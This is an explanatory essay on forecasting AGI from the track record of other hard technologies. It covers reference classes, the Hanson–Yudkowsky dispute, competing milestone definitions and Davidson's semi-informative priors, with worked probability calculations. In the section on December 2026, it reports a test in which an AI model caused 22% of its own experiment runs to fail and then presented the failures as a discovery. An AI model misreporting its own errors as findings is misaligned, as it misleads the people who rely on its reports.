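# Is AI as hard to build as other hard technologies? Weighing the historical record against the arguments that AI is an exception

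## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is as hard to build as other ambitious technologies is an old question in technology forecasting. AI became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. From the start, one of its central aims was what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Seventy years later, nobody has built it. AGI therefore appears to be a typical hard technology, like fusion power. A hard technology is one that experts know or believe to be possible, but that a serious field has to work on for years or decades without assurance of success.

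One view is that AI is like other hard technologies. Most ambitious projects have taken longer, cost more and needed more people than their builders expected, so on this view AI will be slow and expensive to build too. The other view is that AI is an exception because it is software, and a small group with one good idea could be enough to build it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a version of this question in 2008, and the argument has continued since.

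### Duration, scale of effort and suddenness

These two people may not be contradicting each other. "Slow" refers to duration, or how long success takes from the start of serious work. "A few hands" refers to the scale of effort, or how many people and how much money success takes. People who talk about one good idea usually also have suddenness in mind, which is how much of the progress arrives in a single step.

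An invented case shows how widely these can differ. Two botanists at a provincial research station want a seed coating that lets wheat grow in salty soil. They work on it for forty years with two salaries and one greenhouse. In the first thirty-nine years they raise the yield of their test plot from 0.1 to 0.3 tonnes per hectare. In the fortieth they try a new coating and harvest 3 tonnes per hectare, close to the yield of an ordinary field. The project was slow and cheap, but its success was sudden: the last step equalled more than five hundred years of progress at the earlier rate.

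Forecasters call a jump like that a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, measured on a stated metric. The choice of metric matters, because if the botanists had counted coatings tested, they would have seen nothing unusual in year forty. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* separates jumps in a progress curve that is already under way, which seem to be quite rare, from a metric's first move above zero, which presumably happens once for every metric that starts there. "AGI exists" will change from false to true on some particular day however gradual the approach, so that change alone is not evidence that progress was sudden.

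Duration, scale and suddenness tend to go together. If most of the progress depends on one idea, a small group can supply it and the gain comes at once, whereas a long series of small improvements usually needs many people. But this is only a tendency, so an argument about one of the three does not automatically apply to the others. For example, showing that a small team could build AI would not establish when it will be built, and a project that takes decades could still end abruptly.

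Duration and suddenness determine how much time governments, companies and ordinary people have to prepare, and how much of that time comes with visible warning. Scale of effort determines whom to watch. Watching a few large companies may be enough if advanced AI takes many billions of dollars to build, but not if two people with modest equipment can build it.

### The outside view and the inside view

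There are two broad ways to forecast a project of this kind. For example, a builder promises to rebuild a family's kitchen in six weeks, allowing one week to strip the room, two for pipes and wiring, and three for cabinets and tiles. This is an inside view, a forecast made by reasoning about how the particular case works. The family then learns that ten neighbours have had their kitchens rebuilt, that eight of those jobs ran past six weeks, and that the median job took eleven. If the family plans for eleven weeks based only on that record, it is taking the outside view, a forecast made from similar cases without considering the details of this one.

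The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the family takes its figure. That figure is a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something has happened in the reference class. Here the base rate of overrunning is eight in ten. A base rate depends heavily on the choice of class. Suppose four of the ten houses were as old as the family's own, and each of those four jobs took fifteen weeks. Then fifteen weeks may be a better estimate than eleven, but no formula settles which class is right.

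The builder's plan still deserves some weight. Perhaps most of the neighbours' delays came from late cabinets, and this builder already has the cabinets in the garage. That is a specific reason to expect the job to beat the base rate, and the family should ask how good a reason it is. Similarly, an AI-specific argument is a reason to expect AI to be easier, harder, faster or slower to build than the base rate implies. One example is "Software needs no factory". Like the cabinets, it may be decisive, or people may have made similar claims about many of the earlier technologies.

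*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a thought experiment that shows how much an outside view leaves out. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one update a year. It contains only the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researcher-years and the amount of compute (the calculation used to train or run AI systems, counted in arithmetic operations), and the fact that AGI does not yet exist. What probability should this person give to AGI by some later year? They have never heard of neural networks or chatbots and have no opinion on which methods are promising, so anything known about those has to be added afterwards as a correction.

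Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people now use "outside view" to mean many different things, and recommends replacing it with more precise terms. The objection is fair, because saying "I took the outside view" can make a loose analogy seem rigorous. Only the narrow sense, naming a set of past cases and counting their outcomes, is useful here.

### Where to put the finishing line

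A new kitchen might count as finished when the sink works, when the last tile is on the wall, or when the family stops eating takeaway, and these dates can be weeks apart. If forecasters don't specify which one they mean, their forecast can hardly be wrong.

Forecasts about AI can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the answers ought to be close.

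Both questions told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, nonetheless explains the gap by saying that automating occupations takes adoption as well as ability. Grace and colleagues allow that some people may have misread the instruction, but say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds on the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while for those who named a probability for a given year, the figure was 34 years. Since wording can change specialists' answers this much, comparing two people's dates is pointless until both have agreed on the event.

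Three candidates for the event come up again and again.

As defined at the start, AGI can do **nearly all cognitive work at human cost**, a definition that closely follows Davidson's. For example, AGI could close a small firm's monthly accounts, write to the supplier whose invoice is missing, and learn a new tax rule when the law changes, all for no more than a bookkeeper's pay. It could also do the work of a translator or a patent lawyer. A calculator doesn't qualify because it does only one thing, but a collection of narrower programs that together covered nearly all cognitive work would. AGI doesn't need to be able to do physical work such as laying bricks.

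The cost clause can delay by years the point at which a system meets the definition. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that cost 64 times a person's wage when it first matched people's performance would take another three years to cost the same as a person.

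Related definitions set different thresholds. Genewein and colleagues themselves use a lower one, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues list a higher one, which requires a system to equal or beat the best human professionals at virtually everything cognitive. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* compares Anthropic's new model with most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and calls it "almost" AGI. The newsletter acknowledges that this definition excludes most actual jobs. The same model could therefore meet one of these definitions and fall well short of another.

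**AI research without human help.** By this definition, AI reaches the finish line when software can do all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. This milestone is useful because AI would then be improving AI, which might change the speed of all later progress. It could also come well before AGI, since a system might be excellent at running experiments but poor at other work, such as patent law.

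The AI company OpenAI publishes figures on how close it is to this line. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. People still played a central role. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By September it had reached an "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. This line is hard to use for comparisons with the past, though, because hardly any earlier technology reached a point where it could design its own successors, so there are few cases to count.

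An economist may care only about **wide economic use**, when AI affects productivity or employment. That date depends on customers, laws and habits as much as on the technology. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the same lag may not apply to AI. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

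AGI, including the cost clause in its definition, is the sensible finishing line for a question about how hard AI is to build. Wide use mostly measures how quickly a society adapts to a technology that already works. AGI also allows a fairer comparison with the past, because people usually date earlier technologies by the first example that worked. They date the aeroplane to the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, for instance, rather than to the start of mass air travel. The other two finishing lines are still useful, since automated research bears on how fast the last stage of development might go, and economic use on when most people would feel the effects. But a forecast has to use the same finishing line throughout.

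### Why the question is still open in December 2026

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to need 27 years to solve problems of that class. It took about three years, so predictions that AI would progress slowly were wrong, at least in mathematics.

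Leading AI models still fall short at ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye gave them the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and graded the results as they would a colleague's in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. One model, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the systems it was testing. In November, Hong tested six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard for an employee. The best score on a separate set of paid freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in less than eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent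 of freelance jobs*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Part of the question is now historical. We can check whether the past seventy years of work on AI took as much time, as many people and as much money as the record of other technologies would have suggested. The rest of the question is about what remains between present systems and AGI. History helps less there, because AI could have been easier than expected so far and still have its hardest stretch ahead. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their 65% as 65% of the way, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. They also dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because a model could now produce an acceptable one on the first try most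 of the time. Models may master the remaining tasks in the same way, a few at a time, or some tasks may require an idea that nobody has had yet.

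## Choosing the past technologies to compare AI with

A forecaster who compares AI with fusion power stations will expect a much longer wait than one who compares it with mobile-phone apps. So before checking AI against the historical record, we have to decide which past technologies to compare it with. The psychologists who first recommended forecasting from past cases knew about this difficulty, and they thought that some questions had no good set of cases.

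### Where the outside view comes from

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes what forecasters know about the case at hand from what they know about how similar cases turned out. A publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, for example, knows its plot and author, and also knows roughly how well novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty or unreliable. One consequence is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost. Experienced people make this mistake too, often even when they are penalized for it.

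Planners underestimate how long projects will take partly because delays that are unlikely individually are likely in combination. Suppose a building could be delayed by ten independent problems, such as late materials, a strike or bad weather, and each has a 10% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A planner who considers the problems one at a time will correctly judge each of them unlikely, but will still finish late about two times in three. Asking how long similar buildings usually take avoids this error, because past durations already include delays from strikes and storms.

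*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard example, which comes from Kahneman's own career. A team writing a new school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken, the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert's recollection was far more accurate than the team's plans, though Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

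Kahneman and Tversky's procedure combines the class average with what forecasters know about their own case. It starts from the average and moves towards the expert's estimate, going further when such outcomes are more predictable. In their example, an expert thinks a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the expert can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. This score can't be measured for AGI, because there is no series of past AGI arrivals to test forecasts against.

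Most of the experimental support for the outside view comes from small tasks that people repeat. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students answered "1 day before deadline". In another experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

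Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing balls from a barrel. There have been many earlier draws, and the next ball should differ from them no more than they differ from one another. It then makes sense to rely on the record and stop collecting arguments.

Road building comes fairly close to this, and the British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, with Flyvbjerg's help. Flyvbjerg's version requires a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its cases to be comparable. Flyvbjerg also gives two warnings that apply to AI. Such a class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and a forecast from precedent may miss an outcome more extreme than any before it.

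Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of something people must forecast with little or no relevant record, and the date of AGI looks similar. They suggested getting around this problem by forecasting a different quantity. The cost of a new aircraft is little help in estimating the cost of a new drug, but the percentages by which they went over budget are easier to compare, because overruns depend on how realistically people plan, and people in different fields plan in similar ways. For the same reason, past technologies may be a better guide to how far AI's builders will miss their own target dates than to when AGI will arrive.

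### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and those classes usually have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that goes back to Hans Reichenbach's work in 1949.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the reference class problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the thousand people who attended, ten paid. The crowd included ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data, but there is no data on other Canadian scouts.

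In this version of the puzzle, the totals are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. Choosing between the three percentages would have wasted time, and it was more useful to work out how the groups overlapped.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) treats it as notoriously hard and doubts that forecasters have a general method for solving it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, because a probability is a model's prediction and so depends on how the model describes the event. On either account, a base rate for AI is incomplete unless the forecaster names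 the class of technologies it comes from.

### Six classes that AI could belong to

| Class | Typical members | What the class suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large engineering projects | Dams, tunnels, nuclear power stations | It will cost more than its builders plan, possibly several times more | The builders already know how to make the thing |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | Fusion power, a cure for leukaemia | It will take decades, with a low chance of success in any one year | The list is short, and people forget the goals that fields abandoned |
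| Software products | Payroll systems, operating systems, games | A modest team may be enough, though some projects run far over budget | Most products need no scientific discovery |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy | Steam power, electricity, the internet | Such technologies are rare, and their effects take a long time to spread | Only successes qualify |
| Earlier promises about AI | Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s | It will arrive later than its builders say | All the forecasts concern one technology, so they are not independent |
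| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies, political utopias | It will not happen | The members share a hope, not a method |

Some of these classes are too varied to treat as one. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) found average cost overruns of 1% for solar farms and 120% for nuclear power stations, so "large engineering projects" can support almost any forecast unless we specify which projects. The paper also measures overruns from the final decision to invest, when a project already has a design and a cost estimate. Nobody has either for AGI, so the engineering record is more useful for forecasting a data centre than an unsolved research problem.

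The economy-wide class has a different limitation. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and with four technological revolutions of the past fifty years. All of them succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promising technologies fail. They are more useful for estimating how a successful technology affects an economy, though the estimate depends on which ones we pick. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that AGI will have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, which would be much milder than a second Industrial Revolution.

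People remember the boldest of the earlier promises about AI, and the early record of ordinary expert opinion is thin. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, with hardly any detail about how it was done. The organisers of a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop polled their audience but never published the results. Some recent forecasts have also expected progress too late, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did on mathematics. Correcting for the promises of the 1960s would therefore make a forecast of AGI later, while correcting for the 2023 survey would make it earlier.

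The class of ambitious scientific goals comes closest to the definition of a hard technology, and Davidson uses a version of it as one of four reference classes. It is the natural place to start, but it has too few members to settle the question alone.

### The dispute over using the outside view for AI

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as "taw" chose the last class in the table. Many people on the forum expected a singularity, when self-improving AI would rapidly transform the world. taw classed this as a belief in the coming of a new world and concluded that readers should dismiss it, because by taw's count no such belief had ever come true.

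Yudkowsky replied that anyone can choose a reference class to suit their view. Hanson had also taken an outside view of AI, but had placed it among sudden accelerations in growth: the appearance of animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry. The farming population doubled about every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extending the pattern, Hanson estimated that after the next such change the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could have chosen a third class, containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest that any forecast of business as usual will look foolish. He called this contest "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, one side will be able to say that AI obviously belonged in its class.

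Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the experiments on essays and shopping support trusting the record only when there are many similar cases. They don't justify relying on four growth spurts spread over more than 500 million years, let alone refusing to hear arguments about how AI works.

In the comments on the post, Hanson objected to the suggestion that he had tried to end the discussion. He argued that inside and outside views are two ends of a continuum, and that a forecast should be judged by whether the concepts behind it have proved reliable before. Yudkowsky relied on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson wanted to see how well other people had forecast with them. Yudkowsky preferred to list the past events without labels and ask how much we can learn from them about AI.

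Hanson's demand is fair, since detailed reasoning about one's own project also has a track record, which includes the planning fallacy. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) write that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. Someone who says AI has no precedents may be making the same mistake, unless they can name a difference that matters.

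But taw's figure of zero is weak evidence. Anything that people have tried and not yet achieved has a success rate of zero, as powered flight did in 1902. The figure also depends on leaving out people who expected steam engines and factories to create a new world and were largely right.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the use of reference classes but objects to the loose use of the phrase "outside view". People who extend a trend or defer to experts and call it the outside view are relying on the credibility of experiments that tested neither method. A forecaster who has to say "I am counting past cases" instead prompts readers to ask which cases.

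David Manheim, in *Multitudinous outside views*, argues that any choice of reference class depends on a model of the world. To estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer would look at North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. A political scientist might prefer dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but that class has only one member. Each expert chooses a class based on a theory of what might kill Kim. Manheim recommends consulting several models.

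Stuart Armstrong, in *The Outside View isn't magic*, compares the outside view to regression, a statistical technique that estimates how much each feature of a case contributes to its outcome. A statistician enters the number of people, the budget and the team's own estimate as variables, then calculates each one's weight from the data. Once the model explains the data well, there is no need to argue about whether a project belongs with "large projects" or "software projects". Armstrong adds that a handful of data points can form a pattern by chance, and he criticizes Hanson's use of past growth spurts on these grounds.

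Armstrong makes an exception for human bias. We have good reason to think that people who plan AI systems make similar errors to people who planned dams, because they have similar minds, but much less reason to think that AI systems and dams are hard to build in similar ways. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion of comparing overruns instead of dates, though the 2023 survey is a reason not to assume that experts always err towards optimism.

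### Why statistics cannot choose the class for us

With enough data, statisticians can do better than argue. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that has two computer models for predicting which patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks. For every group the hospital has checked, such as women or people over seventy, each model's average prediction matches the share who were readmitted. A model that passes this test for every group in a collection is called multicalibrated. The two models may still disagree about many patients.

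Roth and Tolbert define a new group made up of the patients on whom the two models disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 such patients, and one model gives them an average 30% chance of coming back while the other gives 10%. The hospital looks up what happened and finds that 110 of them came back. The 30% model was clearly wrong about this group, so the hospital corrects it, then looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate, so the process has to end, and by then the two models agree about nearly everyone. In their worked example, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

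AGI is a single case, and its outcome is still unknown. Even a generous list of hard technologies would fall far short of 34,000, and its members would not be the random draws from one population that the mathematics requires. Roth and Tolbert say that their method cannot settle the probability of a single event. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) also notes that several models can fit the same large collection of classes and still give widely different probabilities for individuals. The choice of class for AI therefore remains a matter of judgement, but it is still useful to look hardest at the cases where two forecasts differ, as the hospital does.

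### Rules for choosing a class

Five rules can limit how much a forecaster's preferences affect the result. Scientific goals and software products are useful cases for testing these rules because they shift the forecast in opposite directions.

**A forecaster should define each reference class before looking up how long its members took.** For scientific goals, the forecaster might write down that a goal qualifies if leading researchers called it a central aim of their field and funders supported it for at least ten years. For software, the test might be that a company announced the product with a delivery date. Dropping fusion from the list of scientific goals after seeing how long it has taken would break the rule.

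**The comparisons should share causes with AI, not just a label.** Scientific goals take a long time mainly because nobody knows at the start which method will work, and that may well be true of AGI too. Some also take a long time because each experiment is slow, as when a drug trial follows patients for years. Most AI experiments are quicker, which is a reason to expect somewhat less delay. AI shares the label "code" with other software, and it also shares one important cause, which is that copying a finished program costs almost nothing. But a company that orders a payroll system knows that such systems are possible and roughly how to write one, which may not be true of AGI. Other software may therefore be a reasonable guide to how fast AGI could spread once it works, but a poor guide to how soon somebody will make it work.

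**Failures belong in the comparison.** The list of scientific goals should include fusion, which has gone many decades without success, and goals that researchers gave up on. If the curriculum expert had mentioned only the teams that finished, Kahneman's team would have heard "seven to ten years" and nothing about the 40% chance of never finishing. The software class should include cancelled products, which are harder to find because companies seldom advertise them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn of a related bias in their own data, which include thousands of IT projects. Organisations that keep good records and share them are probably better managed than most, so the typical project may do worse than those in the data.

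AI is best compared with several classes of past technology. Scientific goals resemble AGI in the way that matters most, but they are few, and historians disagree about when work on each began. Software products are plentiful and have clear dates, but most are routine. Because these two classes have different faults, a conclusion that holds for both is safer than one that depends on either alone.

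A forecast is more useful when it gives the estimate from each class of past technologies as well as the average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that comparing AI with scientific goals gives a 15% chance of AGI within ten years, and comparing it with software products gives 60%. Reporting only the average, about 38%, would hide the gap, which is the most useful finding because it shows that the forecast depends mostly on whether AGI still needs a method nobody has found. Evidence on that point would improve the forecast more than a longer list of past projects. How much weight each class should get is a separate question.

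Even with these rules, people will sometimes pick a class to suit a conclusion. One sign is that the definition includes the outcome, as in "technologies that transformed civilisation" or "failed prophecies". Another is that a small change to the boundary reverses the answer. taw's class has a success rate of zero as long as it covers religious and political hopes, but if we narrow it to people who expected a new machine to transform ordinary life, it includes early enthusiasts for railways and electricity, who were right. Yudkowsky's class has both problems. Its two members, life and human design, qualify because they changed everything, and adding the invention of writing or the printing press would make the next change look much less drastic.

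We can also test this class by imagining that it had the opposite record. If most prophecies of a new world had come true, taw could have objected that prophecies have nothing to do with software. That objection would have been good, and it is just as good given that most of the prophecies failed.

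## Turning the comparison into a starting probability

The fullest attempt to derive a probability of AGI from the record of other technologies is Davidson's 2021 report. It estimates the chance that someone builds AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Its estimates are out of date, since they predate ChatGPT and later developments, but the method is still useful because anyone can rerun it with today's date.

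### Laplace's rule of succession

Estimating the chance of AGI by dividing past successes by attempts would give zero until the day AGI arrived. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this kind of problem by imagining someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and who wants to know the chance that it will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after three sunrises the chance of a fourth is 4 in 5.

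To apply this rule to AGI, we can treat each year of research as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures since 1956. Adding the two imaginary results makes one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years up to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. Under Laplace's rule, AGI therefore had about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

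That figure is too high, which is easiest to see by applying the rule in 1956, when research began. With no real failures to count yet, the rule uses only one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so it gives the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

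Sixty-four failures don't fully correct such an optimistic starting assumption. Davidson compares the mistake to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when we know that most buildings last much longer. Similarly, we have reasons to doubt that a hard technology will arrive next year, regardless of how long people have been trying to build it.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's imaginary results but changes how many there are. The most important input is the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before any work began, that the first year of effort would succeed. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson's best guess is 1/300, which is like starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. This implies even odds of success within 299 years.

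The second input is the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes. It controls how quickly real failures change the estimate. Ten successes and 2,990 failures also make 1 in 300, but after 3,000 imaginary results, a few dozen real ones hardly change the estimate. To choose a number, Davidson considers a project with a first-trial probability of 1/100 that then fails for fifty years. With ten virtual successes, the chance for the next year falls only to 1/105. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600. With one, it falls to 1/150, which he finds the most reasonable because fifty years of failure is not very surprising in a project that had even odds of taking a century. He uses one virtual success for most of his calculations but also considers half of one plausible.

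The start date determines how many failures to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since ancient times, and counting every year since 5000 BC equally would cut the chance to 0.22%. But an ancient year contained far less technical progress than a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern years, giving 3.1%. A later start also makes little difference. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%.

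Finally, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. It could be a year, a certain amount of research or a certain amount of compute. Years are the simplest, so Davidson starts with those.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson derives the first-trial probability from four reference classes. The one he trusts most contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. An optimist might conclude that AGI had even odds of arriving within its first fifty years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/50. Davidson more conservatively estimates a 25% chance within the first century, which implies 1/300. He suggests a lower limit of 1/3000, which is about a 3% chance within a century.

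This lower limit is imprecise. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson favours at least a 5% chance within fifty years, which corresponds to about 1/950, three times the lower limit.

His second class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, is a check on overconfidence. If a forecaster gave good odds to every exciting project under way, the forecasts would add up to far more breakthroughs than the world normally sees. Davidson supposes that ten projects could transform society and that the expected number of successes in a decade is below 0.5, which keeps the first-trial probability below 1/100. If the expected number is below 0.25, the limit is 1/300. He puts very little trust in the exact numbers, partly because this check is hard to apply cleanly.

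The third class contains technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two such changes in the past 10,000 years, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. That is one per 5,000 years, but he assumes that such a change is more likely in a year with more technological progress. Progress is now much faster than it was for most of that period, so the upper limit rises to 1/130. He considers this class somewhat informative, though it has only two examples and perhaps neither had as much impact as AGI would.

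AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. This is the best data of the four classes, but Davidson considers this class the least informative because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He describes all these arguments as fairly weak and doesn't use a formula to combine them. He judges that the first-trial probability should be between 1/1000 and 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300, "perhaps higher". He adds that others could reasonably differ from his figures for each class by a factor of three or more.

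### The formula and its results

Only a little algebra is needed to turn the first-trial probability into a forecast. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and assume one virtual success. After n failed years, there has been one imaginary success in N + n results, so the chance of success next year is 1/(N + n) and the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To get the chance of failing for m years in a row, we multiply m fractions of this kind. As with Laplace's rule, nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success within the next m years:

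m / (N − 1 + n + m)

In Davidson's case N is 300, n is 64 and m is 16. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

Suppose nobody reaches AGI by the end of 2026. After those 70 failed years, the chance of reaching it in the next ten, by the end of 2036, is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%. The table shows the same calculation for other first-trial probabilities.

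| First-trial probability | Years until even odds, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The figure fell from 4.2% to 2.6% over six years, even though AI improved enormously in that time, mostly because 2036 is closer and there are fewer years left in which to succeed. The chance for a single year has hardly changed, from 1/364 to 1/370. If we give AGI a full sixteen years from the end of 2026, the probability is again 4.2%.

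Strangely, the chance per year has not risen. The formula depends only on the number of years without AGI, so it would give the same 2.6% if AI had made no progress since 2020. The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment would have received six more letters without news of AGI, so 2.6% is only a starting point.

Davidson concludes that the long record of failure to build AGI can't by itself justify giving it less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036, although people often argue that this record makes AGI very unlikely soon. The table helps explain why. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the chance of success in sixteen years would be 1.6% even without any failures, and sixty-four failures lower it only to 1.5%. Someone who gave AGI a 1% or 2% chance by 2036 because of past failures must therefore have expected, before anyone had tried, that it would take many centuries.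 The record does count against very high probabilities, and if trials are counted from 1956, it tends to keep the chance below 15%.

### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year in which 100,000 people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson's second definition of a trial is therefore a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses a percentage because he does not know whether AGI will take thousands of researcher-years or many millions. With a percentage, each additional researcher-year also counts for less as the total grows.

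To keep this consistent with the figure of 1/300, Davidson compares AI's growth with that of a typical field. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast as the number of papers, one year of AI research contained roughly as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure become about 160, and the sixteen years to 2036 become about 40. The formula then gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, twice the result from counting calendar years. Faster growth also increases the number of past failures, but when the first-trial probability is this low, the extra future trials matter more.

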